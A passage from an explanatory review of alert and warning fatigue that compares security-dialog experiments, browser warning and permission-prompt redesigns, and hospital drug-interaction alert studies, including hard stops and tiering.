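Let v be the positive predictive value, c the cost of reading a warning and checking it, and L the loss when a danger goes through. If a person who reads a true warning always prevents the loss, reading is worthwhile on average when

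v × L > c, or equivalently L/c > 1/v

In the example, 1/v is about 23, so ignoring the warnings is reasonable only if the harm from a missed danger is less than 23 times the burden of a check. If a check takes 20 seconds, that threshold is equivalent to about eight minutes of the prescriber's time. Serious bleeding is worse than losing eight minutes, so on these figures the prescriber should read every warning even though 96% of them are false.

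The break-even point rises quickly under less favourable assumptions. If the reader recognises only half of the real dangers, a missed danger has to be at least 46 times as bad as the time lost to a check for checking to be worthwhile. If, in addition, a pharmacist would catch nine out of ten missed dangers, it has to be 462 times as bad, equivalent to losing about two and a half hours of the prescriber's time.

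The base rate matters even more. If only 1 case in 100,000 is dangerous and the other figures stay the same, reading the warning is worthwhile only when the loss is at least about 11,000 times the effort of a check. For a 20-second check, that is a loss of 62 hours. Warnings about expired certificates on ordinary websites may be closer to this case, where Herley's argument is most persuasive.

Who bears the loss also matters. A computer user who ignores a warning bears at least part of the loss, but when a prescriber ignores one, the prescriber saves time and the patient bears most of the harm. Dismissing the alert may therefore suit a busy prescriber even when reading it would be better overall.

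Clinicians seem to weigh the stakes. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* draws on interviews at an American hospital. One clinician accepts false positives for more serious risks. Another often disagrees with the alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doesn't recall it ever helping them catch a new case.

### Why people still miss the true warning

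A prescriber who ignores all 2,080 warnings in the example misses the 90 that are true. The software detects 90% of the dangerous orders, but its warnings prevent none of them. This happens even when ignoring every warning is a reasonable policy. To ignore only the false warnings, the prescriber would have to read enough of each one to tell whether it is true, which is the effort the policy was meant to save.

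People may also adopt the policy because their early experience is misleading. True warnings are rare, so if they arrive at random, 36% of prescribers in the example would see none among their first 23 warnings, and 11% would see none among their first 50. Those prescribers could reasonably conclude that the warnings are never true.

Dismissing a warning then removes the chance to correct this belief. A prescriber who overrides a true alert may never hear about the harm, which might appear days later under another doctor's care. Baysari and colleagues note that hospital doctors rarely get feedback on their prescribing, and even more rarely on how they respond to alerts.

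False alarms can also weaken responses to later true alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Ancker and colleagues cite studies of audible and visual alarms in which people responded less when false alarms were frequent, because they learned, consciously or not, that the alarm was unreliable. In some of these studies, people also performed worse on the task that the alarms interrupted.

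One proposed mechanism is probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as alarms are true. A person who did this would heed about 4% of the warnings in the example. If they chose which ones to heed without reading them, they would catch about four of the 90 true warnings. When nothing distinguishes one warning from another, matching is a poor compromise, because the best policy is to check all of them or none, depending on how the harm of missing a true warning compares with the effort of checking.

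The rarity of true warnings can affect even people who read every warning. In the example, someone who assumes that every warning is false will be right 96% of the time, so they may need strong evidence to take one seriously. They may also miss an unexpected danger during a brief look that would have been enough to confirm an expected one.

None of this shows that people work out whether heeding a warning is worthwhile before they dismiss it. Habituation could produce roughly the same behaviour without any decision.

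### How junior doctors describe alert fatigue

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia between August 2024 and March 2025. Baysari also co-authored this study, so it isn't fully independent support for her earlier account of habit.

The doctors described several different problems as alert fatigue. Sometimes they didn't notice an alert, mostly when it was a kind that doesn't interrupt. They also recognised alerts from a title, keyword or colour and skipped the rest. One doctor read an alert carefully the first time and afterwards remembered only that it wasn't relevant, not which drugs it concerned. Others clicked automatically, and one compared this to a game of "whack-a-mole". A few instead felt tired because working out how to respond to an alert took so much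 effort.

Newton and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue is a matter of degree. The accounts also suggest that the term covers more than one mechanism. Failing to notice an alert is close to habituation, automatic clicking is a habit, and the effort of interpreting alerts is a form of overload. A doctor may experience all three during one shift.

Some doctors said they had broken the pattern of automatic clicking, for example when they moved to a new role or made an error. One, however, described becoming complacent again after an error, once nothing had gone wrong for a long time. Habituation theory predicts this relapse, but it would also occur if doctors were reasoning about risk and lowering their estimate with each uneventful week.

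Many participants believed that fatigue affected senior clinicians more, but the more senior participants said they felt less of it than when they were junior and now needed less effort to choose the right response. One recalled that as a junior doctor they had often selected "advice ignored" without really understanding why. In such a case the doctor lacked the knowledge to use the alert, and was neither habituated nor making a reasoned judgement.

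Interviews can't show how common this is, and the doctors could report only what they had noticed. Many didn't feel fatigued by the alerts they dismissed after a glance. Newton and colleagues recommend adding clinicians' own reports to objective measures of alert fatigue. Those reports would capture frustration and effort well, but they might miss the clinicians who dismiss alerts most easily.

### The lack of an agreed measure

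Hospitals can't tell whether they have reduced alert fatigue unless they can measure it. Ray and colleagues found that only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined stated a measure of alert fatigue, and that review used the number of alerts. Using that number assumes that more alerts cause more fatigue, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. Ancker and colleagues cite two earlier publications that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

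The same review suggested that future studies count inappropriate overrides and test separately for mental overload or desensitization. Ray and colleagues propose a different measure, a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. To validate it, they suggest checking whether such falls occur together with overload, desensitization or distrust of the alerts.

The baseline is a weakness of the proposal. Clinicians who already ignore most alerts will probably respond poorly to a new one from the start. Their responses can't fall much further, so the measure would show little fatigue in the hospitals where it is worst. To avoid this, researchers could measure the baseline with newly qualified clinicians, or in a hospital that is introducing alerts for the first time.

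Ray and colleagues also propose using override rates to recognise fatigue. A fatigued clinician should override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, because someone who has stopped engaging with alerts doesn't distinguish between them. But in Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatients, override rates varied considerably by type. Interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Ray and colleagues suggest that prescribers may have underestimated the severity of interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts didn't make it clear.

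That reasoning works for general exhaustion but less well for habituation, which is partly specific to the stimulus. People should habituate faster to an alert that appears every hour than to one that appears every month, especially if the two look different, so unequal override rates don't rule out habituation.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Changing a warning's appearance does not decisively show whether people dismissed it out of habituation or by reasoned choice. Renewed attention could mean that they had habituated to the old design. But people who had a reasoned policy of ignoring the old warning may also read an unfamiliar one, since it might be about something else. Experiments with polymorphic warnings have the same problem. A better test is whether people still pay attention once they know that the new design carries the same kind of message.

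A more informative experiment would vary the number of warnings and the share that are true independently, as Baysari and colleagues did, but would also tell participants after each response whether the danger was real. It would need to include some true warnings that participants have the knowledge to recognise, because reading time alone doesn't show whether decisions became worse. The explanations predict different results:

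| Change | Habituation | Habit | Overload | Reasoned dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More warnings, same share true | Attention falls | The usual click becomes more automatic | Attention falls if the warnings crowd together | No change |
| People learn that most warnings are now true | Little change at first | Little change at first | No change | They start reading again |
| Less other work, same warnings | Little change | Little change | Attention improves | Some improvement, because time costs less |
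| Higher stakes, stated only in the warning's text | No change if people don't read it | No change | Little change when people are busy | People heed more warnings if they judge each one |

The predictions in the second row differ most clearly. In the invented example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the positive predictive value from 4.3% to 31%. Reading the warnings would then be worthwhile if missing a danger were only about three times as bad as the effort of a check. If people knew this and still didn't read them, the effort of checking would be a poor explanation for their behaviour.

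The last row should be read with caution, because a person who has decided to ignore every warning of a certain kind won't notice the higher stakes either. Researchers could distinguish such a decision from habituation in a hospital by making one alert more accurate without changing its appearance, and telling a random half of the prescribers about the improvement. If only the informed half responded better, their earlier dismissals would have been largely due to a decision to ignore the alert.

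## Which design changes improved responses to security prompts?

In experiments, people made better decisions when they had to interact with the important part of a dialog before continuing, and far more people heeded a browser warning when the safe choice stood out. Chrome reduced interruptions by showing some permission requests as a small icon. These results are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things. A person can notice a detail without understanding it, or refuse a request without reading it, and a refusal makes them safer only if the request was dangerous. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of repetition.

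### Making people handle the key detail

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested ways of drawing attention to one field in a dialog. In the first experiment, online workers evaluated three browser games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which claimed to need a new version of Silverlight, a Microsoft plugin, and displayed an imitation Windows installation dialog. The publisher field read "Microsoft" for some participants and, for others, "Miicr0s0ft", a sign that the software might be harmful. Each of the 2,277 participants who reached the dialog saw it once, in one of twelve designs.

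Some designs blocked the install button until the participant had done something, but participants could always cancel. The main designs were:

- **Typing:** the participant retyped the publisher's name.
- **Swiping:** the participant moved the mouse across the name from left to right.
- **Delay:** a yellow highlight spread to the name, and the install button stayed off for five seconds.
- **Pop-up:** a small box asked the participant to look at the name and click "OK".
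- **High contrast:** the name appeared in yellow on black, and nothing blocked the button.

| Design | Installed software from the real publisher | Installed software from the fake publisher | Installed from the fake publisher and couldn't identify its name afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Pop-up | 68% | 55% | 46% |
| High contrast | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Swiping | 56% | 36% | 26% |
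| Delay | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Typing | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed the fake publisher's software almost as often as the real one's, so the publisher's name hardly affected their decision. Typing and the delay each roughly halved installations from the fake publisher and barely reduced installations from the real one. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the improvement from swiping alone was not. The pop-up, which people could dismiss with one click, had little effect.

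Typing the name improved people's attention more than their decisions. Of the 31 people who typed the fake name and then installed the software, 23 could later pick that name from a list, so they had evidently seen the odd spelling and installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them.

In the second experiment, an online game asked 573 people for permission either to store a cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer. With the ordinary dialog, 51% granted access to all their files and 57% allowed the cookie. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues lengthened the delay from five to ten seconds, the share granting file access fell from 27% to 19%, but the share allowing the cookie also fell, from 36% to 24%. The longer wait apparently made people give up on the game without making them any better at recognising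 a dangerous request.

Having to type out the permission also deterred people from accepting a harmless request. Only 2 of 28 people granted access to their files, but only 7 of 30 allowed the cookie. Testing only the dangerous request would have made both designs look better than they were.

### Forced engagement after many repetitions

None of these participants had time to get used to the new designs. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "yes" button worked, and the field under test showed how many dialogs the person had answered so far. After 150 seconds, the field changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

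With the ordinary dialog, 14% of participants pressed "no" at the first opportunity, compared with 15% with high contrast, 58% with swiping and 73% with typing. Among people who saw the dialog only once, high contrast had worked about as well as swiping. The ordinary and high-contrast dialogs were quicker to answer, so those participants had seen more of them, but the results were similar (13% and 19%) when the researchers stopped the repetition after 22 dialogs. High contrast may therefore help with a rare warning but do little for a frequent one.

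The third experiment couldn't measure how much attention people had lost, because everyone had seen many dialogs. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, added groups who saw only a few. Repetition made people less likely to respond to the change in the ordinary dialog, but not in the two designs that forced them to interact with the field. The researchers concluded that these two designs appeared resilient to habituation.

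*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of this study with the original software and 570 new participants. The table shows the share of people in each study who pressed "no" when the instruction first appeared.

| Dialogs answered beforehand | Ordinary, 2014 | Swiping, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swiping, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
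| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

Swiping again worked better than the ordinary dialog, but this time its effect weakened with repetition. The fall from 55% to 37% is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.015 in a simple comparison of the published counts). The median response time for swiping also fell, from 32 seconds among people who had seen one dialog to under 5 seconds among those who had seen twenty. Some of that drop comes from learning how to swipe, but people may also have learned to swipe across the text without reading it.

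Typing should be harder to do without reading, but it took the longest of all the designs, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected people to find it annoying. They suggested reserving it for decisions where a mistake would be particularly severe.

These experiments measured whether people noticed a changed sentence over only a few minutes. Pressing "no" also ended a dull task, so people who disliked swiping or typing had an extra reason to try it. This could exaggerate the benefit of both designs.

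### Consequences for careless answers

A person can also pay attention and still give whatever answer makes the dialog go away. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón tried to reduce both automatic and false answers in their 2007 study of dialogs with randomly placed buttons. *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* describes software that asked users about the context of a decision and then chose or suggested a course of action, which works only if users answer truthfully. The varied dialogs kept changing the form of the required answer and delayed it, which made automatic answers harder. The audited dialogs warned users that the software would forward their answers to someone else, to discourage false answers.

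A later paper on the same approach, *Using reinforcement to strengthen users' secure behaviors*, reports that varied dialogs made people's responses significantly more thoughtful. Auditing improved them further when auditors penalised unreasonable answers. The paper also found that rewards for secure behaviour worked. Penalties and rewards give people a reason to answer well, so an improvement would be consistent with people having had reasons to dismiss prompts and responding differently once the incentives changed. Busse and colleagues consider audited dialogs unrealistic in many settings because somebody has to review the answers.

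Busse and colleagues tested a small financial penalty in their main experiment, with 1,236 online workers. Each dialog asked whether to display a message, which turned out to be an inspirational quotation. Participants were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". In two of the three payment groups, each correct acceptance added 2.5 or 10 cents to a bonus of up to 50 cents, and accepting an unknown message wiped out the whole bonus. The third group had no bonus.

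A 2.5-cent bonus reduced the share of unsafe choices by 12 percentage points, and a 10-cent bonus reduced it by 14 points. Participants who had more to lose at their first mistake also made slightly better choices afterwards (a correlation of 0.13). Both results fit the earlier evidence that people are more careful when more is at stake, although the consequences of real mistakes are usually less immediate.

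The same experiment gives a more favourable result for swiping. With the ordinary dialog, people who first answered twenty dialogs made unsafe choices 16 percentage points more often than people who first answered one. With swiping, the difference was about one point. But dangerous messages made up roughly half of the messages in the one-dialog group and about one in twenty in the twenty-dialog group, so the 16-point rise could come from repetition, the rarity of danger or both.

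### Number matching in login approvals

Some login systems send an approval request to the account owner's phone after someone enters the correct password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger one request after another until the owner approves one by mistake or to stop the interruptions. Number matching makes this harder because the owner has to enter the number displayed on the login screen into the phone to approve the login.

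Number matching resembles the typing design but is harder to complete carelessly. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' dialogs displayed everything the participant had to type, so a careless person could copy it and continue. With number matching, the number appears on the screen of whoever started the login, so an owner who receives an unexpected request doesn't have it and can't approve the request by reflex.

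Number matching protects people who aren't paying attention, which swiping and typing can't do. It fails if the attacker persuades the account owner to enter the number, for example by posing as technical support. The dialog experiments don't provide an estimate of its effect, because they measured whether people noticed information already in front of them. An estimate would require comparing how many fraudulent logins owners approve with and without the number, among accounts that attackers target equally often.

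### A clearer choice without better understanding

Google changed both the explanation and the layout of Chrome's certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the redesign (SSL is an older name for the encryption that certificates support). The team removed technical terms and lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade. The new text had the heading "Your connection is not private" and a short sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal information such as passwords.

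The new layout promoted the safe choice, an approach that Felt and colleagues call opinionated design. A bright blue button took the user back to safety. The link to continue to the site was plain grey text, which appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

To separate the effects of text and layout, the team randomly showed different versions to users of Chrome's test releases for a month in 2014. Each version appeared more than 4,000 times.

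| Text | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text added 1.2 percentage points and the new layout another 26.2. The text's true effect may be slightly larger, because the button for continuing was a little bigger in the second version, but the layout clearly mattered much more. Yellow did worse than grey, although the team had expected yellow to convey risk better.

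Google then released the grey version to everyone. Adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% months later, between December 2014 and early January 2015. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings. Because the figures come from different periods, a change in which websites triggered warnings could have affected them, but the rise is close to the one in the randomised experiment.

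The lasting improvement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the new design would work for frequent prompts. Most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, according to Felt and colleagues. A typical user would have seen only a handful of the new warnings by January, while participants in the dialog experiments saw more than that within a minute or two.

The redesign did much less for comprehension, which Felt and colleagues considered more important than adherence. They tested comprehension with 7,537 responses to one-question surveys that showed the text of warnings from different browsers in the same layout.

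In one question, respondents chose whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email, which was the correct answer, or might give the computer malware. The share who answered correctly rose from 37.7% with the old Chrome text to 49.2% with the new text. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the new text mostly reduced a misunderstanding that the old text had encouraged.

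When asked what information a hacker might see if the warning appeared on a bank's website, only 18% of respondents chose bank statements, whichever of the two warning texts they saw. More than 60% thought the hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their computer. Respondents did have some sense of when a warning was more likely to be true, since they rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site. They did so with every browser's warning text, so this can't be attributed to the new wording.

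People who overestimate the danger may still act safely, which helps to explain how adherence could rise without better understanding. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks. Some of the additional people who left were avoiding an attack, and others were turning away from a harmless site with a badly configured certificate. Some may also have missed the link under "Advanced" or switched to another browser to reach the site. The team found no complaints on Chrome's help pages from people who couldn't find the link, but it couldn't measure how many people switched browsers.

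Better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* reports an online study in which 733 people responded to four existing warnings and two redesigned versions of each. Some of the new versions significantly improved participants' understanding and motivation to choose the safest action. But the researchers couldn't show that participants responded differently to high and low risks. A warning that makes people more cautious regardless of the risk will stop more harmless activity as well as more attacks.

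### Showing messages between tasks

The redesigned dialogs still appeared while people were trying to do something else. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people respond better to security messages that appear at less busy moments. The theory is that even two simple tasks interfere with each other, either because they share limited mental capacity or because both need the same mental process at once.

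The researchers, several of whom also ran the habituation scans, first used fMRI. A permission warning interrupted participants while they were holding information in mind for another task. To judge the warning, they had to recall what they had learned about security. This kind of recall depends on the medial temporal lobe, a brain region involved in remembering facts and events.

Activity in that region was substantially lower when a warning interrupted the task than when participants had only the warning to respond to. The size of the drop predicted how often they disregarded warnings. When a warning came immediately after the task, activity was about the same as with the warning alone. In a second experiment, conducted online, people disregarded a browser warning less when it appeared at moments of low interference.

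These results concern overload more than habituation. Better timing could help even with a message that someone has never seen before, and it doesn't stop a message from becoming familiar. People might still develop the habit of dismissing messages more slowly if they no longer click them away to get back to work, but testing that would require repeated messages over weeks.

Good timing can also benefit the interrupted task. *Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment by Bailey and Konstan in which people made twice as many errors when interrupted during a task as when interrupted between tasks, and were up to 106% more annoyed.

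Delaying a message until the user pauses is only possible for messages that can wait, such as reminders about updates, backups and malware scans. A certificate warning can't wait, because it concerns the page the user is trying to read. The software must also recognise a pause. Jenkins and colleagues used mouse movements and questionnaires to check whether a moment was suitable.

### Reducing the number of prompts

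If repetition weakens attention, the most direct remedy is to interrupt people less often. Chrome's notification requests, in which a website asks to send messages even after the user has left it, were an obvious candidate. Bilogrevic and colleagues report that these requests made up 74% of all Chrome permission prompts in March 2020. Users granted only 10% of them on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. The Android rate may be higher partly because users had to press "Allow" or "Block" before they could continue browsing, while desktop users could ignore the prompt.

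Google designed a quieter prompt for Chrome that didn't demand an answer. On desktop computers, it was a crossed-out bell in the address bar, which people could click if they wanted notifications. Chrome used it when a website was among the 5% with the lowest acceptance rates, when the user had refused three prompts in a row within 28 days, or when the user had chosen it in the settings (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024, *Don't Interrupt Me*).

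In a randomised comparison with more than 40 million users and over 100 million prompts, a quieter version of the notification permission prompt reduced unnecessary actions, such as refusing or closing a prompt, by up to 30%. The rate of granting permission fell by less than 5%, so most people who wanted notifications evidently still allowed them.

Part of the 30% reduction follows from the design itself, since people have less reason to dismiss a prompt that isn't in their way. The quiet version still saves effort, but the experiment measured interruptions and acceptance, so it doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. If attention recovers when prompts become rarer, the users who benefited from the quiet version should have made better decisions about other requests, such as those for their location or camera.

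The three triggers took little account of what the user was doing. Harbach and colleagues therefore developed a machine-learning model that runs on the user's device and determines when to quiet a prompt, and they deployed it in Chrome. They also studied users' attitudes to the change, which the earlier experiment had not done.

Firefox instead lets a site request permission for notifications only if the user has interacted with the page in the previous five seconds. The rule is based on the assumption that users are more likely to want a request that follows their own action. This is a fairly loose test of intention, because clicking to close an advertisement also counts. A stricter rule would allow the request only after the user clicked a button labelled for that purpose, so that the prompt confirmed a choice they had already made.

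Browser makers sometimes also add warnings. In October 2025 Google announced that, starting about a year later, Chrome would by default ask for permission before opening a public website that doesn't use an encrypted connection. To limit repetition, the plan exempts insecure sites that a person visits regularly. With this exemption, one mistaken approval can prevent later warnings about the same site, as it can when Firefox remembers a certificate exception.

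Removing prompts can also help attackers. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which asks for approval before a program makes changes that affect the whole computer. Users complained about the number of prompts, so by default Windows 7 stopped asking when people changed Windows' own settings. It did this by letting certain Microsoft programs gain full rights without a prompt, and security researchers soon showed that malicious software could use those programs to gain the same rights.

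## Which design changes improved clinicians' responses to alerts?

Like browser makers, hospitals have tried blocking dangerous actions, making serious warnings stand out and removing minor ones. In a randomised trial, an alert that blocked the order had a large effect on prescribing, but the trial ended early because the alert delayed treatment for four patients. Gentler changes have often been associated with higher acceptance, meaning that clinicians more often changed or cancelled an order so that the alert no longer applied. A hospital can also raise acceptance by deleting the alerts that clinicians usually override, so higher acceptance doesn't always mean that clinicians read alerts more carefully.

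### Separating serious alerts from minor ones

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same interaction-checking service. One displayed alerts differently according to their severity, with a hard stop for the most severe, and the other did not distinguish them by severity. The researchers analysed 71,350 alerts about adult inpatients from February 2004 to February 2005.

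| Alerts accepted | Tiered hospital | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure doesn't show that clinicians paid attention to the alerts, because the hard stop prevented them from ordering both drugs. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and clinicians at the tiered hospital accepted those at almost three times the rate. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about these results, suggests that clinicians there had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. The acceptance rate for all alerts is the same as for moderately severe ones, so the most severe alerts were probably too rare to affect the average.

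Comparing two hospitals can't show that tiering caused the difference in acceptance. The hospitals had different clinicians, patients and prescribing software, and the study didn't measure acceptance before the tiered hospital introduced its tiers. The sample of tens of thousands of alerts makes it almost certain that acceptance differed between the hospitals, but it doesn't help to explain why. The researchers also counted every accepted alert as a success, whether or not the patient was better off without the drug.

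Other evidence on tiering is mixed. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022), a review of 60 articles, lists two before-and-after studies in which acceptance rose after a hospital introduced or adjusted tiers. In one, prescribers became four times as likely to accept an alert, but the hospital had also changed the alerts' appearance, tailored them and adjusted the period over which the software checked each drug. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain and colleagues, 2019) compared 39 studies and found that tiering did not appear to increase acceptance. It also found that the studies measured acceptance in incompatible ways, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

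Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston largely gave up tiering in 2015, when its outpatient clinics moved to a commercial records system. The old software had three levels like those Slight and colleagues described, with a hard stop for the most severe drug combinations. The new software interrupted clinicians at all three levels and distinguished the levels only by colour, icon and label. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for moderate ones.

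The new software used a different database with many more interactions of doubtful importance. This can't fully explain the fall, because acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with warfarin, for example, it fell from 31.7% to 17.9%. Besides the tiers, the hospital had also changed how alerts appeared. The old software displayed an alert as soon as the clinician selected a drug, while the new one displayed all the alerts together when the clinician signed the orders, and a single click could override them all. By that point the clinician had finished most of the prescribing and may have been reluctant to start again.

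### Blocking the order

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses "hard stop" both for absolute blocks and for alerts that only a third party, such as a pharmacist, can lift. Two hospitals at the University of Pennsylvania began testing an alert of the second kind in August 2006, in a trial that Strom and Schinnar describe in detail in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011).

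The alert concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. When a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the software displayed a message that it couldn't process the order and that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

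The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the alert or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk. In the control group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but didn't display it. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near-hard-stop alert | Pharmacist's phone call |
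|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 57% | 13.5% |

The share of alerts followed by a new order fell by about half, from 86.5% to 43%, which is a very large effect for a software change. Strom and Schinnar describe the clinicians who saw the alert as 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but this figure appears to be the adjusted fall in the odds.

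The ten-minute limit may have exaggerated the effect. A pharmacist might not have phoned within ten minutes, so some clinicians in the control group could have changed their minds too late to count. In the alert group, any clinician who persuaded the pharmacy to supply the drug without a new order in the software would have counted as giving the desired response.

The alert worked best in the first three months. The share of desired responses then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the effect may have started to wear off. Habituation is one possible reason, but clinicians who triggered the alert saw it only three or four times on average. They may instead have learned from each other how to get around it.

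Each month, the researchers also looked for harm that the alert had probably or definitely caused. They found four cases:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient didn't receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One patient received warfarin a day late.
- Another received warfarin three days late.

The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. According to Penn Medicine, the university's ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial about six months after it began. Before the trial, the board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

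The trial doesn't show whether the alert did more harm than good. Four cases of delayed treatment among 52 patients is a high rate, but the researchers didn't establish how many patients bled because they received both drugs. Without that figure, nobody can weigh the delays against the bleeding that the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar say that finding out would require a further review of the records of patients who received both drugs.

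A false alarm from a hard stop can delay treatment by days, whereas one from an ordinary alert wastes a few seconds. Hard stops therefore suit combinations that almost no patient should receive. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends using them "extremely judiciously", for example when a pregnant patient is prescribed isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects. Warfarin with the antibiotic was a less suitable choice because some patients urgently need both.

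Powers and colleagues also conclude that hard stops are useful but need to be introduced carefully. According to TechTarget's report on their review, the researchers in one study thought clinicians accepted the hard stops because the stops were rare. The review recommends involving clinicians in the design and checking for harm, since hospitals that skip user testing are more likely to cause unintended consequences.

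Requiring physicians to talk to a pharmacist before overriding an alert doesn't always change their decision. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in which physicians needed a password to override certain interaction alerts. They had to get it from a pharmacist, who explained why the two drugs shouldn't be combined. Physicians still overrode the alerts at a high rate, according to *Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?*, a news report on the study. They may have had good clinical reasons, or they may have been unwilling to reconsider an order they had already committed to. Failure to read the warning can't be the only reason, because the pharmacist had explained the interaction to them.

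### Switching alerts off

A hospital can also remove the alerts that clinicians find least useful. This should give clinicians more time for the remaining alerts and, if repetition dulls attention, make them more attentive. But the override rate will probably fall even if neither happens.

Suppose a hospital displays 80 minor alerts and 20 serious ones a day. These figures are invented.

| | Alerts | Accepted | Override rate |
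|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80 | 2 | 97.5% |
| Serious | 20 | 6 | 70% |
| Total | 100 | 8 | 92% |

If the hospital deletes the minor alerts, its override rate falls from 92% to 70%, although clinicians respond to the serious alerts exactly as before. They act on six alerts a day instead of eight, because the other two were minor alerts. If acting on those two was useful, patients are slightly worse off.

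Something similar seems to have happened at an urban medical centre that stopped displaying drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after it. A review, *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, reports that acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9% in what appears to be the same study. It also gives two totals, 19,217 and 4,461 alerts. If these are the numbers before and after the change, clinicians accepted about 400 alerts in the first period and about 175 in the second, so they changed less than half as many orders even though the acceptance rate nearly doubled.

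Brigham and Women's Hospital provides better evidence because it measured acceptance separately for each level of severity. In March 2016 it hid the least severe interaction alerts in its new software, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Over the next six months, acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of moderate ones rose from 6.9% to 9.2%. Neither rate had ever included the hidden alerts, so removing them from the count can't explain the increases.

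The improvement in clinicians' responses was small, and they still overrode about nine in ten of the remaining alerts. If the number of alerts had been the main reason for overrides, halving it should have lowered the override rate more. Perhaps clinicians had already stopped trusting the system and didn't notice that it had improved. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the change in responses could have come from clinicians getting used to the new software.

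To find out whether clinicians read the remaining alerts better, a hospital would have to follow the same alerts before and after the change and have reviewers check the responses against patients' records. If clinicians are reading better, they will change more of the orders that need changing without changing more of the sound ones. If they change more of both, they have only become more compliant. The hospital would also need to count the dangerous orders that go through because the alerts for them were removed. Ray and colleagues' proposed measure of alert fatigue, which tracks appropriate responses, could be used to assess the responses but not to count these missed orders.

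Choosing which alerts to switch off is also difficult. Van der Sijs and colleagues found few frequently overridden alerts that a Dutch hospital could safely switch off for everyone. The 18 physicians and six pharmacists they interviewed gave some reasons for switching alerts off that were questionable on safety grounds. The researchers suggested investigating alternatives, such as rewording alerts, adapting them to a physician's specialty, or displaying them without interrupting while the patient's test results stay within limits.

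### Using information about the patient

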